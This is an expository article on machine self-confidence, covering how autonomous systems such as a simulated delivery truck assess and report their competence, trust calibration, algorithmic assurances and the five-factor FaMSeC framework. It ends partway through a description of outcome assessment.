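# Machine Self-Confidence: How Autonomous Systems Assess and Report Their Own Competence

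## When to hand a task to a machine

Machine self-confidence is an autonomous system's own assessment of its competence at a task, including how far its models and methods can be trusted. The system computes this assessment from much the same information it uses to choose its actions, then reports it to a person who must decide whether to rely on the system. The idea is studied in robotics and in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Much of the work comes from a group at the University of Colorado Boulder. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) set out the idea for systems that plan under uncertainty, and *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gathered the group's results into a framework of five factors.

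The group's standing example is a delivery truck that drives itself across a road network with a load of doughnuts. A motorcycle gang roams the same roads and will steal the load if it intercepts the truck. The truck's software can estimate where the gang is from sensors along the roads. A human dispatcher supervises without detailed knowledge of the software, and cannot steer but can approve the run or cancel it before it starts. *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018) describes an earlier version in which an unmanned vehicle leads a convoy past a hostile pursuer, and the supervisor can also switch the vehicle between aggressive and conservative driving.

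Whether a dispatcher should approve a run depends on the stakes and the odds. Suppose a completed delivery earns ten points, a capture loses thirty and a cancelled run loses five. If p is the chance of a completed delivery, approval is worth 10p − 30(1 − p) on average, which is 40p − 30. That is better than the certain loss of five when p is above 0.625. These numbers are invented, but Israelsen and colleagues describe an experiment that paid people similarly, with a heavy penalty for captures and a light one for cancelled runs. In practice the dispatcher has to guess p for this map and this starting position, perhaps after watching the truck do well or badly somewhere else.

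### Why people misjudge machines

People can usually tell from someone's performance on one task how well they will do related ones. Someone who sees a driver handle an icy hill can infer a good deal about how that driver will handle rain or a narrow street. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that this kind of inference breaks down with AI programs, because a program's competence may be far narrower than any person's. He thinks many people made this mistake with GPT-3, an early large language model, when they saw it do well on one task and assumed it had the related abilities a person would have.

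A dispatcher can err in both directions when judging from an autonomous truck's record what else it can do. A truck that can deliver doughnuts can almost certainly deliver bread or medical supplies, since the cargo does not change the difficulty of the route. But its record may be of little help in predicting whether it can save fuel, avoid potholes or keep strictly to the speed limit, because the designers may never have planned for those demands. The truck's competence depends on which conditions its software takes into account. The dispatcher cannot see that from outside, and might think the change of cargo is the bigger step.

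Misjudgement leads to two opposite mistakes, which Parasuraman and Riley defined in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can involve failing to monitor the machine or making biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives cases of each. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 failed to take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse occurred in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of their benefit.

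False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, often because designers ignore how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault occurs in one run out of a thousand, and a detector catches every fault but also goes off in one percent of sound runs. About ten of every eleven alarms will be false, so an operator who learns to ignore the detector is acting sensibly. Parasuraman and Riley add a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with it, which a dispatcher can do little to prevent or correct.

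For the dispatcher, misuse means approving runs whose odds are too poor, and disuse means cancelling runs whose odds are good. Both mistakes depend on the odds at the time of the decision, so a well-judged approval can still end with the gang taking the doughnuts. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists wrong estimates of the value of the automated or manual option among the causes of both mistakes. This is the cause that a report of machine self-confidence could plausibly remove.

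### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust and reliance are different, though people often treat them as the same. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as delegating a task, taking over the controls or aborting a run. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system and still not use it because there is no time or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

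The difference between the trust people say they have in a system and how they use it matters when measuring whether a self-confidence report helps. Israelsen and Ahmed cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise the trust people reported, but their behaviour did not follow. They conclude that designers should aim to correct what people do with a system, which observers can record, more than what people say they feel about it. Self-confidence reports are one kind of algorithmic assurance, a signal that a system gives to bring a user's trust into line with its abilities.

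Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They use resolution to mean how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. Trust can be well calibrated on average and still have very poor resolution. If half the maps are easy, with a 90 percent chance of delivery, and half are hard, with a 30 percent chance, a dispatcher who always estimates 60 percent is right on average but wrong on every map. With the payoffs above, 60 percent falls just short of the 62.5 percent needed to approve a run, so this dispatcher cancels everything and loses five points a run. A dispatcher who could tell the maps apart would approve the easy ones, cancel the hard ones and gain half a point a run on average. Almost all the value of a competence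 report comes from helping people tell such cases apart.

### The truck as a Markov decision process

To compute anything about its chances, the truck's software needs a model of the task. The usual one is a Markov decision process, or MDP, which describes a sequence of choices by four ingredients:

- **States:** the situations that can arise. Here a state is the pair of positions, truck and gang.
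- **Actions:** what the truck can do from each state, namely go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put.
- **Transition probabilities:** the chance of reaching each next state, given the current state and action. In some of the Boulder simulations the truck reaches the intersection it steers for with probability 0.7 and otherwise ends up at a different neighbouring one.
- **Rewards:** numbers that encode what the user wants. In the basic example the truck loses 100 for every step on which it is neither caught nor at its destination, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it and gains 1,000 if it arrives uncaught.

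"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This simple version also assumes that the sensors can show the gang's position at every step. If they cannot, the software has to plan over probabilities of where the gang might be, which is a harder, "partially observable" problem.

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. Its value from a state s is the total reward it collects on average from there, with later rewards counting for less:

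$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a truck that spends three steps on the road and then arrives collects −100 − 90 − 81 + 729 = 458. Without discounting, it collects 700, or −1,300 if the gang catches it at the same point. The best policy has the highest value, and a solver is an algorithm that searches for it.

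The value is an average, so it can leave out most of what a dispatcher wants to know. At even odds between 700 and −1,300, it is −300, which is far from either outcome. The reward distribution, which is the spread of total reward over many runs of one policy, shows more. Israelsen and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs of an optimal policy on a typical map and found two separate clusters of totals, one for deliveries and one for captures. Deliveries were slightly less common. Because the policy was already optimal for that model, a better planner would not have improved the odds, which were poor because of the map and the starting positions.

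Most real planners approximate the optimal policy, because solving large problems exactly takes too much computation. Value iteration, the standard exact solver, updates its estimates for every action in every state until they settle. On a network of 45 intersections, the two positions make a manageable 2,025 states. A second gang raises the number to 91,125, and each further variable, such as fuel or closed roads, multiplies it again. Monte Carlo tree search, a popular approximate method, simulates possible futures from the current state only, and generally gives better policies the longer it runs.

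Herbert Simon called this predicament bounded rationality, meaning that a reasoner in the real world has limited computing power, information and means of acting. Israelsen and colleagues apply the term to designers as well, who build some factors into the model, such as the usual behaviour of the gang, and leave out others, such as the effect of freak weather on the sensors. While the assumptions hold, the truck should perform about as well as its designers intended. When one fails, performance often drops sharply, though it may not if, for example, the gang's motorcycles break down too. A truck that did well in testing can still surprise its dispatcher, mainly because nobody can list every assumption in advance, let alone check them all.

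### Competence, and competent by whose standard

Competence is the degree to which a system can reach the results an evaluator requires, on a given task in given conditions. The definition includes an evaluator because someone outside the system has to set a competence standard, the minimum result or quality that counts as good enough. For a truck delivering doughnuts, the evaluator might be the dispatcher, the bakery's owner or a city official, and they may care about different things, such as delivery time, damaged doughnuts or police tickets. A standard can concern the truck's results or how it achieves them.

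One possible standard, based on the rewards, is breaking even. A truck that arrives after n steps on the road earns a total of 1,000 − 100n, so it at least breaks even if it arrives uncaught within ten steps. An evaluator can choose a different standard, and that choice can change whether the truck counts as competent. Suppose that on a certain map a truck arrives within six steps in 50 percent of runs, arrives later in another 30 percent, and loses its load to the gang in the remaining 20 percent. The truck is competent for a baker who needs three in four deliveries to arrive, however late, but not for a clinic that needs three in four to arrive within six steps.

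These figures help distinguish four things that are easily confused. The *probability of success* is how often the machine succeeds, and it depends on what counts as success. It is 80 percent for the baker and 50 percent for the clinic. *Competence* is how those results compare with the required standard. It can also take into account how narrowly the machine succeeds or fails, and in what manner, so a truck that misses the deadline by one step need not rank with one that never arrives. *Machine self-confidence* is what the software computes about its own competence before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose its model assumes the gang rides more slowly than it really does, and the truck arrives in 95 percent of its simulations. The *accuracy of that self-confidence* is how close this estimate is to the real figure, and here the estimate is fifteen points too high.

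A system's high self-confidence is not evidence that its confidence is accurate, and a system that performs badly can still predict its performance accurately. A truck that the gang catches nine times in ten, and whose software predicts that rate, is very bad at deliveries but very useful to a dispatcher, who cancels the run and loses five points. The harm from an inaccurate figure depends on whether it changes the decision. Reporting 95 percent when the true rate is 80 does no harm under the payoffs above, because both figures call for approval. If the true rate were 55 percent, the same report would lead the dispatcher to approve runs that lose eight points on average, when cancelling would have lost five.

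Self-confidence also involves how well supported a prediction is. Two trucks might both compute an 80 percent chance of success, one using a model that past runs support and the other using guesses about the gang. A dispatcher would want to know which truck was guessing.

### Before, during and after the run

To approve or cancel a run, the dispatcher needs an assessment beforehand, which the software can base only on its model and whatever experience it already has. If the truck has never driven on a road network, there is no record to check the model against. An assessment during the run can also use what has happened so far. If the operator learns that a road has closed, they can ask again whether the truck will make it, then let it continue or step in if there is a way to do so. After the run, the question is whether the truck needs better software or hardware before the next one.

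In *Can You Do This?*, Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues (2020) designed a framework for robots that can answer questions at all three points. They distinguish introspection, by which a robot determines what it can do at all, from self-assessment, by which it estimates how likely it is to accomplish a particular task. They demonstrated the framework as a proof of concept on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, which shows that such dialogues are feasible but not whether they improve anyone's decisions.

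An early estimate can also become outdated. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir list the usual reasons in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023): the machine wears or breaks, the surroundings are uncertain, or conditions drift away from those in which engineers validated the system. A dispatcher who approved a run with an estimated 80 percent chance of success may be supervising one with a much lower chance ten minutes later, while the screen still shows 80 percent.

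## Algorithmic assurances and user trust

A dispatcher forms an opinion of an autonomous delivery truck whether or not its software reports anything. The way it drives, the condition of its paint and the numbers on the control screen can all affect how willing the dispatcher is to rely on it. Israelsen and Ahmed call such influences assurances, and describe a loop from the machine to the person and back.

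In the truck's case, the loop might start when the screen shows a 40 percent chance of delivery. The dispatcher reads the figure, trusts the truck less for this run, and becomes more likely to cancel it. If the run goes ahead, the truck's driving provides new evidence and the loop starts again. The software could also record whether the dispatcher approved the run and adjust its next message, but Israelsen and Ahmed knew of no system that did so.

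The loop can break at several points. The user may never receive the message. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, gives the example of an alarm bell in a factory whose workers wear earplugs. The user may also receive the message but not change their decision. When a truck reports no uncertainty about its plan, the dispatcher may take the silence to mean that the plan is sure to work, or may remember that earlier plans went wrong and dismiss this one too.

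Trust has several parts, and a message may affect only one of them. Israelsen and Ahmed focus on three: belief that the machine is competent, belief that its behaviour is predictable, and a sense that the situation is normal. A truck that always pulls to the left is predictable but not competent. In an experiment by Muir and Moray, people learned to trust a simulated pasteurizing plant with an unreliable pump because the pump's errors were consistent.

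### What counts as an assurance

In their published survey, Israelsen and Ahmed define an assurance as "an AIA property or behavior that can either increase or decrease user trust". An AIA, or artificially intelligent agent, is anything that acts on a goal and has at least one capability such as planning, perception or learning, so even a bottle-capping machine qualifies. Israelsen's 2017 definition was "A property or behavior of an AIA that affects a user's trust", with a note that the effect could go in either direction.

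In 2017 Israelsen sorted research on algorithmic assurances by whether designers intended a feature to influence trust and whether the researchers had collected data from users. The later published survey covers only designed assurances and sorts them by how closely they are tied to the machine's main task. Its abstract also defines assurances more narrowly, as programmed components "expressly designed to calibrate user trust".

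The two definitions can classify the same signal differently. The survey's title comes from HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which promises the astronaut Dave that things will be all right after it has killed the rest of his crew. That promise is an assurance under the broad definition if it changes Dave's trust at all, but not under the narrow one, because it is not meant to bring his trust into line with the facts.

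Engineers who verify and validate systems already used "assurance" to mean structured evidence that a system meets its specification. Israelsen and Ahmed call this hard assurance, and limit their survey to soft assurances, which are meant to influence a user's trust and behaviour. A certificate that the truck's brakes meet a standard is a hard assurance, and a warning on the dispatcher's screen that they are overheating is a soft one. Hard evidence can sometimes serve users too. Raman and colleagues devised a method for non-experts to give a robot instructions in structured everyday language. If the instructions are workable, the software builds a controller that provably carries them out. If not, it shows the user which ones are the problem.

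### Seven classes, from integral to supplemental

Israelsen and Ahmed arrange seven classes of designed assurances on a scale from integral to supplemental. Removing an integral assurance would change how the machine does its job, while a designer could remove a supplemental one without affecting performance. From most integral to most supplemental, the classes are value alignment, interpretable models, human-like behaviour, user interaction, self-assessment, information visualization and user assessment. Designers have to plan for integral assurances from the start but can add supplemental ones late. Israelsen and Ahmed warn designers not to expect both kinds to have the same effect on users.

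*Value alignment* means giving the machine goals that match the user's. If U_A(a, s) is the utility the machine assigns to action a in state s, and U_H(a, s) is the user's, the ideal is that both pick out the same best action in every state:

$$\arg\max_{a} U_A(a,s) = \arg\max_{a} U_H(a,s)$$

The condition concerns only the best action, so doubling every number on the machine's scale would not change whether the condition is met. Users see the result in how the machine behaves. In the survey's convoy example, an operator who has supervised older escort vehicles notices that a new one, which learned its policy by a method that limits risk, handles dangerous situations better. This kind of assurance fails when designers leave something out of the rewards. Suppose the delivery truck's rewards omit police tickets. If speeding saves two steps, worth 200 points, but leads to a ticket that the bakery's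 owner would count as a loss of 500, the truck will speed, and the owner may think it very competent until the tickets arrive.

*Interpretable models and processes* are ones a user can inspect and follow directly. If the escort vehicle chooses its turns with a decision tree, a branching series of tests, an operator puzzled by a turn can trace the tests that led to it. Israelsen and Ahmed imagine an operator who does this and learns that the vehicle was poorly equipped for the turn the operator would have preferred. But users may misread the model, or understand only part of it, and so rely on the machine wrongly. Huysmans and colleagues found decision trees and tables generally easier to interpret than alternative formats, but better for showing how a model treats one case than for showing its overall pattern.

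*Human-like behaviour* makes use of people's practice at reading one another. Kwon and colleagues studied how a robot can use movement to show what it is trying to do and why it cannot do it. An escort vehicle might start down one road, then turn back and take another to show the operator that some limitation ruled out the first. But a human manner can affect trust without conveying anything about ability. When Google demonstrated its Duplex telephone system in 2018, the person who took the call assumed the caller was human. Seeming human also does not always raise trust. In a coin game run by Wu and colleagues, people risked more coins with an opponent they believed was a computer than with one they believed was a person, although a program played both.

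*User interaction* makes the user a source of information or a partner in planning. Tellex and colleagues worked on an assembly robot that asks a person for help when it detects that conditions do not match its internal model. Kaupp and Makarenko's navigation robot asks its supervisor for information only when the expected benefit passes a threshold, which they set through trials with people. Users learn a machine's abilities by working with it. However, a lack of requests is reassuring only if the machine can detect its own trouble, and a user who has come to depend on its requests may not be checking for faults it misses.

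*Self-assessment* covers signals that inform users of a machine's limits without requiring their involvement. Israelsen and Ahmed compare it to a subordinate telling her supervisor what she can and cannot do, and what she would need for a given job. Machine self-confidence is a form of self-assessment. In the escort example, the vehicle's software compares an unfamiliar road network with ones it has already met and reports how well its planner is likely to cope. Some statistical models are well suited to such reports. A Gaussian process, for instance, gives each prediction a margin of error that widens as cases get further from the training data. A self-assessment goes wrong when the model behind it is flawed from the start or stops fitting the world, and the reported figure may not reveal the problem.

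*Information visualization* presents the output of the machine's models visually. A robot developed by Chadalavada and colleagues projects its planned path onto the ground. Hutchins and colleagues proposed a "trust annunciator panel", whose indicators show how uncertainty in the sensors and the planner will affect the mission. Displays fail when they leave out or distort something the user needs. A plot can show how one or two quantities vary, as Israelsen noted in 2017, but there is no equally simple way to show ten.

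*User assessment* leaves the judgement to users, who get raw readings or simply watch the machine. A trained operator who sees a high speedometer reading on a stationary vehicle can work out that its wheels are probably spinning. This approach takes designers little work, but Israelsen and Ahmed list several strong assumptions behind it. Users must be able to form a good enough picture of the machine and be similar enough to draw the same conclusions. More striking cues must not distract them, and common biases, such as giving too much weight to recent events, must not mislead them. These assumptions are reasonable for trained military or factory staff, but much less so for the general public.

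### Overlaps and ordering

The boundaries between the classes are loose. Israelsen and Ahmed note that self-assessment and visualization can overlap, and they list Hutchins's panel both as a display and as a way to communicate self-confidence. Kahn and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how likely a vehicle is to collide, so that the vehicle slows down when the risk rises. The survey lists this work under value alignment because the caution is part of how the vehicle drives, and also under self-assessment because the network estimates the uncertainty of its own predictions.

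The order of the classes is also open to doubt. An escort vehicle that stopped making gestures would drive as well as before, while an assembly robot that could no longer ask for help might not finish its work. By the survey's own test, requests for help are more integral than gestures, yet its scale ranks human-like behaviour as more integral than user interaction. Israelsen and Ahmed partly allow for this by placing each individual assurance at a single point on the scale and letting the classes spread over long stretches of it.

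The scale works better for judging a particular design than for ranking whole classes. For example, a self-confidence figure is supplemental if only the dispatcher uses it, but integral if the truck's software uses it to refuse every run with less than a 60 percent chance of success.

Israelsen and Ahmed also distinguish component assurances, which describe one capability, from composite ones, which combine several. Their main example of a composite is self-confidence, which can combine five assessments into one figure that a novice can read. They leave open how best to combine assessments, and whether the combined figure affects a user in the same way as its parts would.

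### Explanations and proofs

The survey also classes explanations as self-assessment, but an explanation of a single decision serves a different purpose from a competence report. Suppose the dispatcher asks why the truck turned left, and the software replies that a sensor had just detected motorcycles to the right. That may be true, and a good reason to turn left, even if the truck has only a 30 percent chance of delivering its load. The dispatcher needs that estimate to decide whether to cancel the run, although it does not explain the turn.

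Israelsen and colleagues make a similar complaint about research on explainable AI, which they think usually assumes that the machine can already do its task. Its methods therefore do not help the machine assess whether it should be given the task. An explanation produced afterwards may also be inaccurate, because it can simplify the machine's process or describe a different one, whereas an interpretable model is the one the machine uses. Explanations can still complement the machine's assessment of its own competence. If the dispatcher knows the odds are poor because the gang happens to be near the depot, it may be worth waiting an hour.

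Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification. A proof might establish that the truck never enters a closed road, or that the gang catches it in fewer than 10 percent of runs from any starting point. Within its assumptions, a proof is stronger than an estimate from simulated runs because it covers every case the model allows, not just a sample. But Israelsen and colleagues argue that formal methods require strong assumptions about the task and the machine's design, which break down under uncertainty. If the gang buys faster motorcycles, a proof that assumed the old speed no longer applies.

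A confidence figure computed from the same outdated model would fail for the same reason. Israelsen and colleagues therefore want self-confidence to include checking whether the model still fits. They have not settled how self-confidence reports relate to formal methods for certifying a machine's behaviour.

### Raising trust and calibrating it

The survey does not show that assurances make users' trust match a system's ability. Much of the work it covers proposes methods without testing them on users. Israelsen wrote in 2017 that the explainability research he had reviewed contained no experiments measuring changes in people's reported trust. The researchers were mainly building what engineers thought users should have. The later survey still lists it as an open question whether anyone can show that a specific assurance causes a specific behaviour.

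The studies that did involve users had mixed results. Israelsen and Ahmed report that people felt safer around small flying robots when Szafir and colleagues gave the robots movements inspired by character animation, but this does not show that the robots were safer. Desai and colleagues came closer to calibration. They varied the reliability of a robot that searched a building for victims, and operators changed how much they let it work on its own. But the operators responded to the robot's performance, not to a message about it. In an experiment by Wickens and colleagues, unreliable cockpit data affected the outcome without measurably changing pilots' reported trust.

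The payoffs from the dispatcher's example show why the distinction matters. On the earlier mix of maps, half easy and half hard, approving a run instead of cancelling it gains an average of 11 points on an easy map and loses 13 on a hard one. Suppose a friendly voice leads dispatchers to approve 20 percentage points more runs on both. Their trust has increased, but they lose an average of 0.2 points a run. A report that raised approvals by 20 percentage points on easy maps and cut them by 20 on hard ones would gain an average of 2.4 points a run. The overall approval rate would stay the same, so an experiment that measured only that rate would find no effect. Israelsen made the same point about the escort vehicle, whose operator should accept its plans only when they suit the situation.

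Features not designed as assurances can also outweigh the intended ones. An operator may ignore an excellent report on a vehicle's planning ability because the vehicle has loose panels and rust holes. Israelsen suggests asking operators who have worked with a machine to rank the features that affected their trust. If the designed assurance ranks near the bottom, it probably needs more work.

The University of Colorado's publication record lists 61 citations for Israelsen and Ahmed's survey, which indicates some influence but does not show whether the citing authors adopted its classes. Israelsen and Ahmed's later work with other colleagues shifts the emphasis from trust to competence. Their 2025 paper treats perceived competence as one of several influences on trust and aims for machines that report their limits truthfully and objectively. An assurance in the survey's broad sense is judged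 by its effect on a user, but an evaluator can also check a competence report's accuracy against the machine's actual results before any dispatcher sees it.

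## The five factors of machine self-confidence

Hutchins, Cummings and colleagues coined the term "machine self-confidence" in 2015. In their version, experts judged the limits of a system's abilities and set its confidence values by hand, and the indicator panel described earlier displayed these values to the operator. For the delivery truck, an expert might give the route planner high confidence on small road networks, medium confidence on large ones and low confidence whenever a second gang is present.

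Values set by hand capture what a designer knows, but only for the situations the designer thought of. A designer who forgot about fog, for example, will have set no value to display in fog. Three network sizes, three kinds of weather and one to three gangs already make 27 combinations.

Kuter and Miller (2015) instead tried to compute confidence for planners that break a task down into smaller ones. Their software searches for events that could defeat a plan, then checks whether the planner could repair the plan to get around each one. The more contingencies a plan can survive, the higher the confidence. A truck with two detours available when a bridge closes would report more confidence than a truck with none. The method relies on a fixed store of knowledge about what can happen, so it suits only well-understood settings. If the store has no entry for a gang that fells trees across the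 road, that threat does not lower the score.

Sweet and colleagues (2016) considered both the probability of success and the uncertainty about that probability. Suppose two trucks each compute an 80 percent chance of delivery. If the gang is 10 percent faster than expected, the first truck's chance falls to 75 percent and the second's to 45 percent. The second truck should report less confidence, although it computed the same initial chance. According to Israelsen and colleagues, neither Sweet's group nor Kuter and Miller set formal competence standards for the uncertain parts of the machine's reasoning.

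### Confidence from the planner's own figures

*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) credits Aitken and colleagues with proposing five general self-confidence factors in 2016. Each factor scores one part of the machine's decision process. The software computes the score from figures that the planner produces while solving the task, or can produce by simulating its own plan. The Colorado group calls the framework Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC).

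The software can score a road network that no expert has seen, because experts no longer have to assign a value to each situation. They still choose the formulas, and an evaluator still sets the competence standards.

Israelsen and Ahmed compare machine self-confidence to the Kalman filter, a common algorithm for estimating quantities such as a vehicle's position from noisy measurements. The filter also computes how large the error in each estimate is likely to be, and engineers can check that figure against real data. A self-confidence score would deserve similar trust if it reflected how well the machine's models, data and algorithms fit the task.

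The other inspiration is the safety margin. Engineers are more confident in a design when it exceeds its requirements by a wide margin, and less confident when the quantities involved are uncertain. A truck that usually arrives in six steps when the limit is ten has a margin of four steps, which is comfortable if arrival times vary by one step but not if they vary by five. Each factor is meant to measure such a margin between the machine and a standard.

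### From the dispatcher's order to the finished run

Suppose the dispatcher types, "Get the doughnuts to the hospital by noon, and no speeding." The software first has to turn this instruction into a task it can plan for, including a set of rewards. *Alignment with user intent* scores how well that task matches what the dispatcher wants, based on the instruction and the rewards derived from it. The standard could be whether the rewards rank possible runs as the dispatcher would. If the dispatcher prefers a legal run that arrives at 11:50 to a speeding run that arrives at 11:40, but the rewards favour the speeding run, the score should fall.

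The software also needs a model of how the truck and the gang move. *Model validity* concerns whether that model represents the real world well enough. The assessment compares the model's predictions with the truck's observations, using a threshold for how closely they must agree. If the model gives the truck a 0.7 chance of reaching the intersection it steers for, 69 successes in 100 attempts would fit well and 45 would not.

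A solver then turns the task and the model into a policy. It usually has to approximate, and *solver quality* measures whether the approximations are acceptable for this task. If the solver learns from data, the factor also covers whether the data suit the problem. The assessment compares the policy and its simulated results with a minimum solution quality. In the Colorado group's method, that minimum comes from a trusted solver, a stronger planner that uses more computing resources.

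*Outcome assessment* compares the predicted spread of a policy's results with what the evaluator will accept, because even a perfect policy can do poorly on a difficult map. The results might be simulated rewards, arrival times or captures, and the standard might be arrival by noon with the load intact. The evaluator can also set standards for how the truck travels, such as staying at least four intersections away from the gang.

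*Past experience* uses records of earlier runs, by this truck or others, to estimate how the next run will go. Its standard is a set of thresholds for how much each kind of experience should count. Ten runs on the same road network may be more informative than a hundred in another city. The factor applies even to a truck that does not learn, because old records can change the confidence it reports without changing how it drives.

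Alignment compares the software's version of the task with the dispatcher's, while model validity compares it with reality. The two are easy to confuse because a perfect alignment score would also require the model to describe the task the dispatcher has in mind. If the dispatcher and the software both assume that the gang rides at 60 kilometres an hour, but it really rides at 90, alignment can be high while model validity is low.

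Israelsen and colleagues (2018) used an athlete to illustrate the difference between solver quality and outcome assessment. Solver quality is like the athlete's ability, and outcome assessment is like the athlete's view of how the game will end. A very able athlete may know that the team is too far behind to win, while a weak and naive one may completely misjudge the team's chances.

The five factors cover only decision-making, and the list is not complete. Perception has no separate factor because the machine is assumed to sense its surroundings well enough.

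### Changing names and scales

The names of the factors have varied from paper to paper. In 2018 Israelsen and colleagues called alignment "interpretation of user intent and task". *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment* (2022) lists task interpretation, model quality, model validity, expected outcome and past experiences. Solver quality is missing from that list, apparently replaced by "model quality". But in the abstract of the group's 2025 paper, "model quality" means model validity.

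The scales have varied too. The 2018 paper discusses all five factors on an illustrative scale from −1 (complete lack of confidence) to +1 (complete confidence), but its formula for solver quality gives values from 0 to 2. A solver quality of 1 means complete confidence on the first scale, but on the second it means that the planner performs exactly like the reference planner.

By 2022, Israelsen and Ahmed let each factor have its own scale, as long as users could tell which direction meant more confidence. The 2025 paper scores outcome assessment from −1 to 1 and deliberately keeps a scale of 0 to 2 for solver quality.

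### Which factor should move

Separate factors can help diagnose a problem only if each one responds to changes in its own part of the process. In 2025 Israelsen and colleagues described five changes to the delivery task and the factors they expected to respond, but these expectations are not measurements.

| Change to the delivery task | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| The truck tries the task for the first time, with rewards that match the supervisor's preferences exactly | Alignment higher, past experience lower |
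| The supervisor's input leaves the right rewards uncertain, and the truck did badly on this network before | Alignment lower, past experience lower |
| The model divides time and space more finely | Model validity higher |
| The tree-search planner runs more simulations | Solver quality higher |
| The truck must pass through an extra location, which gets farther from the goal, or has less time | Outcome assessment lower |

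Past experience is lower in both of the first two cases, although having no record is different from having a bad one. The 2018 version scored a first attempt as zero and a bad record as negative. The difference matters to a dispatcher, who might risk a trial run with an untested truck but not with one that the gang has caught five times on the same roads.

The third expectation holds only if the finer model is also accurate. A model that tracks the gang street by street but gets the gang's speed wrong may fit the world no better than a coarse one.

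A change meant for one factor can also affect others. If the finer model doubles the number of positions from 45 to 90, the number of combined truck and gang positions rises from 2,025 to 8,100. Unless the planner gets more computing time, its policy may get worse, and solver quality would fall as model validity rose. Running more simulations can improve both solver quality and outcome assessment, because a better policy may deliver more often.

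### One-way dependencies

Israelsen and colleagues show that a weakness in one factor can distort the meaning of another. They simulated the truck on a road network with several escape routes, using one policy from a solver that had converged, meaning its estimates had settled, and one from a solver that had not. With the unconverged policy, every run ended with a total reward below zero. Since the standard was to break even, outcome assessment gave −1, the lowest possible score.

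That score is a correct prediction for the unconverged policy, but it is misleading about the task, because an optimal policy on the same network had scored much better. A dispatcher who sees only the −1 may conclude that the map is hopeless and cancel the run, when the truck may just need more time to plan. Israelsen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting at least outcome assessment and solver quality together.

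A dispatcher should read the outcome score differently when solver quality is low. But a low outcome score is no reason to doubt solver quality, because even an excellent planner can get a low score on a map where every route is likely to fail.

Both scores depend on the model. If the model makes the gang too slow, as in the earlier example, outcome assessment will be too high. Solver quality may also be high, because the trusted solver plans with the same model and may choose the same escape route. Only checking the model against the real world would reveal the error.

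Israelsen and colleagues regard this order as a set of internal checks, in which doubt about the model is a reason to doubt the other two scores. But the detailed methods cover only outcome assessment and solver quality, which Israelsen and Ahmed call "downstream" factors. Solvers and simulated runs produce numbers that software can easily compare with a standard. Rewards and models are harder to score because choosing them depends much more on what users want and what designers know.

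The first method for outcome assessment, from Aitken and colleagues, assumed that the other four factors were perfect. The method for solver quality dropped the assumption of a perfect solver but kept the other three assumptions. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* later defined a generalized version of outcome assessment. Conlon and colleagues have used a simple form of model validity on exploring robots, but alignment and past experience are still only proposals.

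Some tasks don't need all five factors. Solver quality adds nothing if the problem is small enough to solve exactly. Model validity and alignment become irrelevant if the model describes the task perfectly and the rewards match the user's wishes exactly, though few real tasks meet those conditions.

### One score or five

The simplest way to combine the factors is to list all their scores. In 2018 Israelsen and colleagues treated the total self-confidence score as such a list. This keeps all the information but leaves the dispatcher to interpret it. A dispatcher who does not know how the factors depend on one another might see four high scores and one low one, and approve the run because most of the scores are high.

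Another option is to report only the lowest score, because a serious weakness in any factor can undermine the whole task. This requires the factors to share a common scale. Suppose the truck has an outcome score of 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is better than breaking even, and a solver quality of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 2, which is worse than the reference planner. The outcome score would be reported because it is the lower number, even though solver quality is the problem.

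Even when the factors share a scale, the dispatcher can't decide what to do from the lowest score alone. One truck might score 0.2 out of 1 on outcome assessment because the map is hard, while another scores 0.2 on model validity because the gang has been behaving strangely. Both score 0.9 on every other factor. The dispatcher should probably cancel the first run, but should find out more about the gang before deciding on the second.

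A formula could instead combine the five factors into one number. A plain average would be 0.76 for both trucks, which hides both the weakness and its cause. Multiplying the factors would not work either, because they are neither independent nor probabilities. Israelsen and Ahmed suggest that a total score could serve as a quick signal, which users could break down into its factors when they need to. The dispatcher could then see why the two trucks differ.

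Israelsen and colleagues also mention, but do not develop, a rule that would account for the one-way dependencies. Such a rule might show the outcome score only when model validity and solver quality both meet their standards. That would require a reliable measure of model validity before the run, which a truck on a new road network cannot have. In 2025 they still described the combined score as "largely notional".

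## Outcome assessment from predicted rewards

Software can already compute outcome assessment, the factor that scores a policy's predicted results against an evaluator's standard, though a total self-confidence score may still be only theoretical. Israelsen and colleagues adapted the method from finance, where analysts weigh an investment's likely gains above a target return against its likely losses below it. For the delivery truck, the "return" is the total reward from a run.

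### From simulated runs to a score

The calculation starts once the planner has produced a policy.

1. The software runs the policy N times in its model of the task, always from the same starting positions.
2. It adds up the rewards in each run, without discounting, which gives a total z_i for run i.
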